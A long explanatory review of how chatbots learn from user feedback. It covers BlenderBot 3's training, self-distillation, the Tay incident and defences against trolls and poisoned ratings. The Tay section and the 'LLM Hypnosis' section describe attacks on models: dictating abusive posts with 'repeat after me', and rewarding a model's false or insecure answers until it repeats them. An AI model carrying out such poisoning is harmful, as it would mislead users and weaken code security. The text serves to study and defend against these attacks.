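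3. It compares the two scores and calculates a penalty, which is large if the bad word is ahead.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, pushing "pizza" down and "dogs" up in that context.

The penalty is

loss = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alternative))

where s_bad is the score of the word in the bad reply and s_alternative the score of the word drawn to replace it. If "pizza" has a score of 3 and "dogs" a score of 1, the penalty is about 2.13. Once training has reversed the two scores, it is about 0.13, and there is little left to gain by pushing further. The total loss is the ordinary loss on good replies plus this penalty multiplied by a constant, which sets how much the bad replies count.

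An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad word without singling out a replacement. The Cringe loss does single one out, but the replacement comes from the same model that made the mistake, so it may be no better. The loss also applies to every word of a bad reply, including "I" and "love", which were harmless.

Adolphs and colleagues also recommend repeating the process. In each round, the model writes new replies (on-policy data), a classifier or a person labels them, and the developer adds them to the training data and trains the model again.

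### Comparing the training methods

Xu and colleagues tested the alternatives on the version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights, because training the 175-billion-weight version for each experiment would have cost too much. They used two automatic measures: the share of new replies that the reward model labelled as good, and the word overlap, scored from 0 to 100, between the new replies and those that lab members had approved or written for the same conversations.

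| What Meta added to the training | Labelled good by the reward model | Word overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All the users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| The bot's messages with users' raw ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| The bot's messages, labelled by a reward model that had learned only from users | 89.5% | 16.8 |
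| The bot's messages, labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, plus a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Imitating users made the bot worse, as one would expect given how many of their messages were bad. Training on users' raw ratings looks like a small improvement on the first measure and a decline on the second, and Xu and colleagues report no significant gain. The ratings were too sparse and noisy to train on directly, but they became useful once a reward model had learned from them and labelled all the other messages. This raised the score from 85.1% to 89.5%, while adding paid judgements and safety data to the reward model raised it by less than one further point.

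These percentages need a warning. The reward model that labelled the training data also graded the results, so a bot that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would get a high grade for doing so. The overlap measure doesn't have this problem, and it improved by little more than one point. (The paper's text also repeats 90.4% for the second round, where its table of results gives 94.5%.)

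Human judgement is better evidence, and Meta collected it for the full-sized model. BlenderBot 3x, released in 2023, went through three rounds of Cringe training. Annotators then judged replies in 213 conversations that it hadn't trained on. They rated 85.3% of the original BlenderBot 3's replies as good, compared with 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three.

Users' feedback was not the only cause of the improvement. Between rounds, Meta's researchers noticed that the reward model failed to catch certain faults, such as repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so they wrote extra rules to catch them. They also cleaned up capitalisation in the training data, discarded labels that the reward model was unsure of, and left out approved examples from users who had written unsafe messages.

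Meta then put BlenderBot 3x on the public website. Over 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of its messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the original. They called its messages off topic less often but nonsensical and repetitive slightly more often, whereas annotators had found it less nonsensical and less repetitive. With so few ratings, the difference could be due to chance.

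### The cost to safety

The annotators in the main comparison saw only conversations that Meta had judged safe. To test how training on feedback affects a bot's replies to hostile users, Xu and colleagues returned to the 3-billion-weight model and sorted conversations into four levels of hostility. Training on the reward model's labels barely changed safety in the three least hostile levels. In the most hostile level, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, even though the reward model was trained partly on safety data.

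The researchers suggest two reasons. The reward model scored replies on many things besides safety, so an unsafe reply could still score well overall. Some of the approved replies that the bot learned to imitate may also have been unsafe.

Meta tried several repairs.

| Training | Labelled good by the reward model | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
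| Reward-model labels | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| Plus one stock refusal | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied refusals | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied refusals and counterexamples | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Penalising unsafe replies with the Cringe loss often made the bot incoherent, apparently because it was trained on many examples of what to avoid but too few of what to say instead.

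Meta next replaced each unsafe reply in the training data with a stock refusal: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" The refusal appeared so often in training that the bot learned to give it even in innocent conversations, which made the bot almost perfectly safe but nearly useless.

Varying the refusals helped. The software inserted a person, place or thing from the user's message into one of several templates. The bot still refused too often, as a model will if its training data shows only when to refuse, so Meta added counterexamples in which a refusal was labelled as a bad reply to a safe conversation. This version kept all of the improvement in conversation and gave safe replies 99.6% of the time.

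The safety figures have the same flaw as the quality scores, since the classifier that picked out unsafe replies for training was also used to judge whether the new ones were safe. Meta had retrained this classifier on annotated conversations from the deployment website, and its score on such conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old classifier was bound to score badly on them because it had screened messages during the deployment, so the unsafe ones that got through were those it had missed. On a set of hostile messages written by paid workers, the retrained classifier scored 79, compared with 86 for the old one.

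### Interpreting users' replies

Most of BlenderBot's users never clicked thumbs up or down, but they did reply to the bot. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations between people and various chatbots and marked every message that contained feedback on the previous reply. After the first few exchanges, more than half of the users' messages did so. People rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, or asked for something the bot had left out. Praise was rare and a poor guide to quality. In one of the two collections the researchers studied, many of the users who praised the model did so after it complied with a harmful request.

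Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every message for this feedback. It found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. *Learning through Discernment* recommends that a system skip any reaction it can't interpret instead of guessing, and trust a user's verdict only where the user can check the result.

Even a correctly understood complaint may not improve the model for other people. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model answer the original questions again, once from scratch and once with the user's complaint. A reward model given the complaint rated both answers about equally. Given only the question, it rated the from-scratch answer higher 81% of the time. Complaints often reveal a preference that wasn't in the question, such as for a shorter answer or a different format, and the next person to ask may not share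 it. Training on the corrected answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### Self-distillation

Two methods from 2026 get more training signal from a user's reply by identifying which of the model's words the user objected to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a model can usually correct itself after reading a complaint. The technique is called self-distillation because the model that has seen the complaint is used to train the same model without it.

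In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Training then takes four steps:

1. The software records how probable the model considered each word of its reply when it wrote it.
2. It adds the user's objection to the original prompt, and the same model recalculates the probability of each word in that same reply.
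3. For each word, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.
4. Training makes words with a positive result more likely and words with a negative result less likely.

If "water" had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.06 after it, the log of the ratio is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. "YES" is still a good answer, so it isn't penalised, whereas the Cringe loss would have penalised the whole reply. The method needs no separate reward model, but if the user changes the subject instead of objecting, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

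Kleine Buening and colleagues used pooled learning, training on about 14,000 real conversations that contained feedback. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, improved on every main test. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, in which another model compares its answers with a reference, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With a random sample of conversations, the gains were smaller, and performance on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly. A smaller model gained eight points on AlpacaEval but also got worse at maths and coding.

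The conversations came from real people talking to other models, and none of them tried the retrained one. The data was therefore off-policy, and the results show better test scores but not whether users were happier. The benefit came from the users' replies, because training the smaller model to imitate only the chatbots' side of the same conversations cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

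They also used the method to adapt a model to individual simulated users. A language model played someone who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers and judged which answers that person would prefer. After 50 exchanges, the simulated user preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. When that user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model quickly adjusted.

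The method adapts to its users so readily that it will adapt to bad ones too. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it can't by itself distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe.

### OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks on a person's own computer. The model runs on a central server, so it can serve several people and learn from all of them. After each user reply, a second model, the judge, rates the assistant's last action several times as good, bad or unclear, and the majority rating becomes a score. If the reply contains a real correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, such as a reminder to check the file first. The assistant's model then recalculates its word probabilities with the hint added to its input, much as in self-distillation. Every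 reply that the judge can assess yields a score, but only some yield a hint, so training combines the two.

The server trains after every 16 samples while continuing to answer users, which is much closer to online learning than Meta's large batches.

In the experiment on personal assistants, a larger language model simulated all the users: a student who didn't want homework to look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took before the assistant met each user's wishes in its first reply three times in a row. The average was 15.0 sessions with a separate model for each user and 10.3 with one shared model. The shared model took 14.1 sessions using only scores and 29.7 using only hints.

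This is some of the only direct evidence that pooling can speed up learning for each user, but it is weak. The shared model also trained on the other two users' sessions, so it had more data. The three users did different jobs and never asked for opposite things in the same situation. The criteria were also crude, with grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long. For a single user, training the weights was no faster than using Mem0, a program that stores notes about the user without changing the weights. Mem0 took 15.1 sessions.

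### More practice from one piece of feedback

Self-distillation and OpenClaw-RL both learn from what the assistant did. If it did badly, a complaint may not reveal a better approach. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) let the assistant practise instead. The software saves a copy of the files before each task. After the user comments on the result, the assistant attempts the same task seven more times on copies, without involving the user again. A frozen version of the original model turns the user's comment into a list of criteria and scores the new attempts against it. Training then favours the higher-scoring attempts.

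Tan and colleagues tested this on a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks, using a small model from Google's Gemma family. On new tasks of the same kind, the untrained model scored 21.3 out of 100. Learning only from the original attempts raised the score to 37.0, and the extra practice raised it to 41.2. The extra practice also outperformed self-distillation given the same seven extra attempts.

The method adapts one assistant to one stream of work and pools nothing across users. The user was again a program, which graded the results against a hidden list of requirements. Even when Tan and colleagues made the feedback misleading 80% of the time, the assistant ended up better than the untrained model, because the criteria also drew on the task and the files the assistant had produced. That test lasted only 20 training steps.

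## What happened to Microsoft's Tay

Tay's misleading feedback came from real people, many of whom thought it was funny, rather than from a program as in the last of those experiments. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted women and Black people. It is still uncertain whether its users taught it to say these things.

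### XiaoIce

Microsoft built Tay after the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot it had launched in China in May 2014. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in his apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that about 40 million people were using XiaoIce. Some reports misstated this as 40 million conversations. He said Microsoft wanted to know whether a similar bot would be as captivating "in a radically different cultural environment".

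XiaoIce had a rougher start than the apology suggests. According to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun?* (2014), Tencent blocked the bot from its messaging app WeChat after six days, claiming that it collected users' personal details, which Microsoft denied. XiaoIce then moved to Weibo, a public network like Twitter, where it replied to every comment that mentioned its name. When the head of a software company complained about the number of replies, XiaoIce wrote about a third of the 64,000 comments under his complaint. It also answered a question about Tencent's founder with an obscene pun.

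### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Lee wrote that Microsoft had given Tay "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot before launch. Microsoft has not published the details, but some of the filtering was visible in Tay's canned answers about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry, and about Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* therefore went too far in concluding that the developers had not filtered Tay's words at all, though the filters clearly missed a great deal.

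*Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from the Nigerian news site TechCabal, puts Tay's first tweet at 1:14 pm. If that is Lagos time, it was 8:14 am in New York, and the tweet's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, confirms this. Tay signed off just after midnight, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), so the usual figure of 16 hours online is right. In that time Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute.

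Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. In one early statement, quoted in The Verge, the company said "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, the company blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In an apology on 25 March, Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerability or say that learning had caused the tweets.

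Lee also promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, on 30 March, the bot was tweeting again. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes it posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, apparently because it was replying to itself. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* reports that the burst lasted 15 minutes. Microsoft made the account private and said it had switched the bot on by accident during testing. This second failure had nothing to do with hostile users teaching the bot.

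### Posts that repeated a user's words

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user typed next. Reporters saw this happen, and nobody disputes that it produced many of the worst tweets.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced how the trick spread. Users of /pol/, a 4chan message board known for trolling, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and spent hours provoking the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user came across the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/. The blog doesn't give a time zone, but if the times are US Eastern, Tay stayed online for another seven hours.

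The blogger guessed that the command was a fixed rule, perhaps left over from development, since a model trained on casual chat would be unlikely to follow such an order so exactly. After a reader mentioned similar chatroom bots from the late 1990s, the blogger found the same command in scripts for ALICE, an older chatbot. Microsoft has never said where Tay's version came from. If it was a fixed rule, Tay did not have to learn anything from users to produce these tweets.

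### Posts that Tay composed

Tay also posted offensive tweets without any such command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), the reporter teased Tay for failing to choose between two pop singers, and Tay replied with an obscene remark about one of them.

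Tay could have produced such replies without learning from its users, because its original training data included public text. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity, a machine-learning researcher, argues that the bot was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". Smerity found that one seemingly witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and expected that many others were also copies. One documented match is weak evidence for so broad a claim, but it shows that an apparently spontaneous answer could have been written before the bot's first conversation on Twitter.

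Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also posted "i love feminism now". A bot that borrows from many strangers' tweets would contradict itself on its first day, whatever its users taught it.

It is hard to tell how common either kind of post was. Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets, but many survived as screenshots, according to the AFP report *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). People shared the most shocking ones, often without the message that had prompted them, so what looks like Tay's own opinion in a screenshot may be text a user told it to repeat. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to confirm to Quartz that any of the tweets were genuine.

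### Lasting changes to the model

To show that users corrupted the shared model, someone would have to find a phrase that one group taught Tay and that Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else. The blog Exploring Possibility Space at first claimed that Tay had reused dictated text in this way, but the blogger then searched for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning.

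The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Microsoft's own descriptions of Tay. Microsoft advertised a bot that got smarter with conversation, and used the words "as it learns" in an early statement. Lee's apology is more ambiguous. Lee wrote that through more interaction "we expected to learn more and for the AI to get better and better", which could equally describe researchers collecting conversations to retrain the model weeks later.

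A shared bot can also pass on what users say without any change to its weights. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe how XiaoIce does this:

1. The software stores pairs of messages, each consisting of something a person wrote and the reply to it. Some come from the internet and others from XiaoIce's own conversations.
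2. It discards pairs that contain personal details or inappropriate content, or that don't suit the bot's character.
3. When a new message arrives, it searches the remaining pairs for similar messages and retrieves up to 400 possible replies.
4. It adds candidates from other sources, including a neural network trained on the same pairs, then ranks them all and picks one at random from those that score above a threshold.

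By 2018 XiaoIce's database held more than 30 billion pairs from its own conversations, and 70% of its replies came from those pairs. If Tay worked this way with weak screening, a reply that trolls provoked could have reached other users as soon as the software stored it. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, called the bot "a search engine". Nobody has verified that claim or shown that Tay reused its conversations, so this explanation remains a guess.

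Users can corrupt a bot that learns from them. The blog quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch. The hobbyist searched the logs and traced the change to one particularly hateful user. Months later the bot still made occasional racist remarks. Microsoft could have searched Tay's logs in the same way and counted its unprompted offensive replies hour by hour to see whether they became more common, but it has published neither analysis.

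### Could Microsoft have foreseen it?

Microsoft presented the incident as an attack that it had failed to foresee. Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but also argued that a company can't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. The /pol/ thread supports the claim that the attack was coordinated, at least after the instructions were posted. Microsoft's explanation fits the tweets that users dictated well but the ones Tay composed badly, because neither the question about Gervais nor the reporter's teasing looks like part of an attack. Microsoft was also generous to itself in using the word "vulnerability", since anyone could use the command by typing three words.

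In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) call Tay's failure foreseeable. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Its developers can't know how it will behave once the public starts teaching it, so they should prepare for surprises. The three had warned in 2008 that not knowing how an artificial agent will behave doesn't excuse the people who release it. They also question how closely Microsoft was watching Tay, and whether it withdrew Tay because of the tweets or the outcry.

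Their argument assumes, without support, that Tay was learning software in their sense. But the abuse was foreseeable even without that assumption, because a bot that publishes strangers' words under a company's name will sooner or later publish abuse, whether or not it learns. The learning problem had a precedent too. According to NDTV, the bot in the 2014 game *Bot or Not?* learned from its conversations with players and ran into trouble after the game became popular on Reddit. If Microsoft's staff wrote Tay's canned replies about Gamergate before the launch, they seem to have expected trolls and thought about hostile topics, but missed the easiest way to make the bot say anything at all.

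A third explanation is that Americans on Twitter behaved worse than XiaoIce's users in China. BBC's *Tay* drew this lesson from the apology. Nobody can test it properly, because the two bots differed in language, country, censorship and possibly software as well as in their users. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because XiaoIce had caused trouble on a public network in 2014. Darrow's *Uh Oh* (2017) reports that Tencent took it offline again in 2017 after it told users that its "China dream is to go to America". This was a political scandal in China, though hardly comparable to denying the Holocaust.

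Zhou and colleagues also describe safeguards that may explain some of XiaoIce's better record, such as prewritten replies to improper messages. Their paper appeared four years after Tay, so it can't show which of these safeguards XiaoIce had in 2016. Microsoft's next American bot, Zo, had the same kind of public as Tay but was designed to refuse to discuss politics or religion and to leave the conversation if a user insisted. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Zo stayed on social networks from 2016 to 2019. That doesn't prove the design made the difference, but it is some evidence that the public wasn't the only cause of Tay's failure.

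### Safeguards that would have helped in any case

Microsoft could have made Tay safer without knowing which explanation was right. The simplest step was to stop it from repeating users' words verbatim, as MIT Technology Review recommended at the time. This would have prevented the dictated tweets with almost no harm to the conversation. In XiaoIce, a reply that merely repeats the user is one of the triggers for changing the subject. Tay would still have needed a filter on its replies, because it could also compose offensive ones on its own.

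If Tay did learn from its users, delaying that learning would have given Microsoft time to screen their messages. Miller and colleagues go further and recommend that such software first learn from volunteers in a controlled setting. Screening depends on how well hostile users can be spotted, which Meta's researchers later measured.

Limiting how many messages the bot learned from each user would have reduced the influence of the most persistent trolls. Suppose a bot learns from 100,000 messages and one person sent 5,000 of them, or 5%. If the developer counts at most 20 messages from anyone, that person's share falls to about 0.02%. The limit is much less useful against a crowd, because 500 people from the same message board could still contribute 10,000 messages. A separate limit on how fast the bot could post would have stopped the loop of 30 March within seconds.

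Finally, someone has to watch the bot and have the authority to switch it off. Miller and colleagues wanted people to check Tay's posts before the public saw them, at least on the first day, so that trolls would never learn whether they had succeeded. At 100 posts a minute and five seconds per post, this would have taken only eight or nine people at a time, and fewer if Microsoft had slowed the bot down. Even without such checks, a person watching /pol/ or Tay's own timeline could have stopped it that afternoon. If the blog's times are Eastern and Tay kept to its average rate, it posted more than 40,000 tweets after the instructions appeared.

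## Keeping hostile and careless users out of the training data

A developer who wants to train on a chatbot's conversations has to decide which of them to trust. The accuracy of a user's feedback is a better guide than the user's manners, since many of the people who were rude to BlenderBot 3 seem to have rated its messages honestly. Meta's researchers call users who give misleading feedback trolls and the others helpers, and in 2022 they measured how well software can tell them apart.

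### The SafetyMix benchmark

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test in which a safety classifier is trained on labels from users who may be lying. The training set has 200 messages, about ten from each of roughly 20 users, and half the users are trolls. Ju and colleagues simulated the users, so they knew the right label for every message.

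Of the several types of troll, two give the clearest results. A standard troll mislabels messages, for instance by marking an insult as safe. A "gaslight" troll sends only subtly unsafe messages, such as a put-down without a swear word, and marks them all as safe.

All the filters start by comparing each user's labels with everyone else's, through a procedure called cross-validation:

1. The software divides the training messages into three parts.
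2. It trains a classifier on two of the parts and uses it to predict the labels in the third.
3. It repeats this with the other parts, until it has a prediction for every message.
4. It gives each message a trustworthiness score, which is high if the prediction agrees with the user's label and low if it doesn't.

The simplest filter removes every message that scores below a threshold. A variant keeps the message but reverses its label. The per-user filter averages the scores of everything a user sent and removes that user's messages if the average is too low. A combined filter uses both scores, so whether a doubtful message is kept can depend on how reliable its author usually is.

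The soft version of the combined filter merges the two into one number:

score = w × (trustworthiness of the message) + (1 − w) × (average trustworthiness of its author's other messages)

With equal weights (w = 0.5), a message that scores 0.7 gets 0.45 if its author's other messages average 0.2, and 0.80 if they average 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would drop the first and keep the second. (The paper's formula and its explanation disagree about which of the two scores a higher weight favours, so anyone who rebuilds the method should follow the formula.)

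| Filter, with standard trolls | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Per message | 19% |
| Message and user combined | 12% |
| Perfect removal of all trolls | 8% |

The trolls added 23 percentage points to the error rate. Filtering by message removed about half of that increase, and taking the author into account removed about four-fifths.

Users' records help because ten flagged labels are much stronger evidence of trolling than one. Suppose cross-validation flags 30% of a helper's labels and 70% of a troll's. Removing every flagged message would remove 70% of the trolls' messages but also 30% of the helpers'. Removing every user with at least six flagged labels out of ten would remove 85% of the trolls and fewer than 5% of the helpers. This requires several messages from each user, so it doesn't work on trolls who make a new account for every message.

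The error rates are better for comparing filters than for judging the classifier. The test set had 900 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, so a classifier that called everything safe would be wrong only 10% of the time. The developer also has to tune the thresholds on messages with known labels, so it can't rely on users alone.

### Why the gaslight trolls got through

With gaslight trolls, the unfiltered classifier had a 21% error rate, and none of the filters did better. Cross-validation can catch a false label only if the classifier can learn from the other messages that the label is false. It can easily learn that a swear word is a warning sign, but a subtle put-down looks much like ordinary conversation, and half the users label such messages safe. The classifier's predictions therefore tend to match the trolls' labels. Averaging by user doesn't help, because a gaslight troll has a consistently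 good record. The filter may even remove the helpers who correctly mark subtle abuse as unsafe, because their labels differ from the classifier's predictions.

These trolls did less harm than standard ones (21% versus 31%), presumably because they taught the classifier only one kind of mistake. But a company would most want to avoid that kind, because a keyword list can easily catch obvious abuse.

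Ju and colleagues also tested their methods on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. The results were similar to those on the benchmark, which is encouraging, but the sample was small. Later, leaving out suspicious users did little to improve the accuracy of Meta's reward model, probably because real users are much less hostile than those in SafetyMix.

### When most users are trolls

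Cross-validation assumes that the crowd is roughly right, so a group of trolls who outnumber the helpers and agree with one another would make the helpers look untrustworthy. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposed a remedy from the grading of school essays, where examiners also differ in consistent ways. Several users rate each message, and a statistical model called latent class analysis estimates how each user tends to rate.

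Suppose Ann and Bo always agree on whether a message is safe, and Cy always says the opposite. Their ratings divide the messages into two groups but don't show which group is safe. Ilagan assumes the larger group is safe, as it should be if the messages come from a decent chatbot. The software can then keep Cy's ratings and reverse them.

In Ilagan's experiments, five users from a pool of 50 rated each of 200 messages. Helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. In the most extreme case, 90% of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time, so about 14% of all labels were right. A majority vote among five such raters would be right on about 2% of messages. The statistical model was still highly accurate, because a developer who knows that a source is wrong 86% of the time can learn as much from it as from one that is right 86% of the time.

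Careless users were harder to deal with. When the 90% rated at random instead of lying, about 57% of labels were right, barely better than chance, and the method sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Random ratings can't be reversed, and only more data can make up for them. But they are less dangerous in one respect, because they don't push the model in any particular direction.

The method needs little computing power because it never trains a language model. But it is demanding for users, each of whom had to rate about 20 messages in these experiments. Some of those messages came from other people's conversations, which raises a privacy problem. Ilagan lacked the computing power to test the method directly against the filters of Ju and colleagues.

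### Feedback poisoning by ordinary users

The trolls in SafetyMix make a classifier worse overall. A more ambitious attacker might want a chatbot to repeat one particular falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether an ordinary user could make a chatbot do this through the rating buttons, an attack known as feedback poisoning.

The attacker in the study can write prompts and rate the answers, but can only reward what the model itself says. To plant a falsehood, the attacker writes a prompt that gets the model to state it at least some of the time, then rewards the model when it does. After training on those ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask a normal question.

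In most experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them dishonest, and then tested it on questions with two answer choices. The share of answers that claimed a made-up animal was real rose from 5% to as much as 65%, and the share that accepted a false story about the stock market rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who ran only such tests would not notice the problem.

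In the stock market experiment, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the total, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the dishonest ratings all push the model the same way on one question, while ordinary ratings concern other things. For example, thousands of honest ratings on recipes and essays can't correct a false claim about an animal that nobody else has asked about. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about poisoned training text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

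If this holds for real chatbots, a large user base gives less protection than one would expect. It protects popular subjects better than obscure ones, since more honest users would presumably see the same false claim about a popular subject and rate it down.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the made-up animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were dishonest. In a preliminary run with 5,000 dishonest ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but few real attackers could supply half of a company's feedback. The exception was computer code, where the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions with only 200 dishonest ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already write than to make it believe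 something new, which fits their results.

There are other reasons for caution. The models had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots. The researchers used an existing collection of ratings in place of honest users. They trained directly on the ratings, with no filter and no separate reward model to smooth out odd ones, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. This is far smaller than the effect with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable.

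The study shows that the attack is possible in principle and takes few resources to try, but not that anyone has changed a commercial chatbot this way.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

There seems to be no published test of a defence against this exact attack. The closest recent work is *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026). It considers an attacker who takes a set of honest comparisons, each marking one answer as better than another, and secretly reverses some of them.

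Their defence doesn't try to work out which comparisons are false. It asks how much damage each one could do if it were false, and removes the most dangerous ones. For simple models the developer can calculate this before training. Suppose the model currently gives A a 70% chance of being the better answer. An honest label pushes it towards A with a strength of 0.3 (the part it hasn't yet learned), and a reversed label pushes it towards B with a strength of 0.7. The gap between the two is 1. If the model gives A a 90% chance, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, and the gap is again 1. The possible damage therefore depends only on how different the two answers are:

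impact = β × (size of the difference between the two answers' features)

The features are numbers that describe an answer, and β is a fixed training setting. The developer ranks the comparisons by impact and removes the top K, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. A gentler version keeps those K comparisons but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons from a Reddit-based collection, with 30% of the labels reversed. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured how far the trained model was from one trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attacker reversed the highest-impact comparisons, the distance was 0.155 without a defence, 0.064 with the gentler version and 0.018 with removal.

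That result is the best case for the defence, because the attacker had reversed exactly the comparisons that the defence removes. Against an attack aimed at a chosen behaviour, the researchers also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. With the penalty alone, the distance was 0.130, and removing comparisons as well reduced it only to 0.118.

The defence also removes comparisons between very different answers, which are often the most useful, and most of those it removes may be honest. In some of the tests with fewer false labels, the defence did more harm than the attack. The mathematical guarantee fails if the developer sets K too low, and setting it too high throws away good data, but nobody running a public chatbot knows how many of its ratings are false. The proofs also cover only log-linear models, which add up fixed features of an answer and are much simpler than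 a chatbot. Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for more complex models.

### Medians, trimmed means and clipping

In federated learning the server has no text to check, but it can look for updates that are very different from the rest. Suppose five phones send these changes to one weight: 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 10. The first four come from honest users and average 0.15.

| How the server combines the five updates | Result |
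|---|---|
| Mean | 2.12 |
| Median (the middle value) | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest, average the rest) | 0.17 |
| Mean after clipping each update to 0.5 | 0.22 |

The plain mean is about 14 times too large because of one phone. By sending a bigger number, that phone could move the mean by any amount without changing the other three results. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean, which the server calculates separately for every weight, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything at all. The paper found that attackers can considerably damage a plain average even by sending moderate values, which are hard to spot.

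Unlike the other methods, clipping keeps part of the bad update. In the example, the hostile user's phone still contributes 0.5, more than twice as much as any honest user's. Developers such as Google use clipping for privacy, and it limits sabotage as a side effect.

There is also a limit to what any method can do. For one common class of problems, Yin and colleagues proved that the error can't fall below roughly

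α/√n + 1/√(n × m)

where α is the share of hostile devices, n the number of examples on each device and m the number of devices. With 10% hostile devices, 100 examples on each and 10,000 devices, the first part is 0.01 and the second 0.001. A hundred times as many devices would cut the second part to 0.0001 and leave the first as it was. Recruiting more users therefore reduces ordinary noise but doesn't dilute an attack, as long as the attackers' share stays the same.

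### When the server sees only the sum

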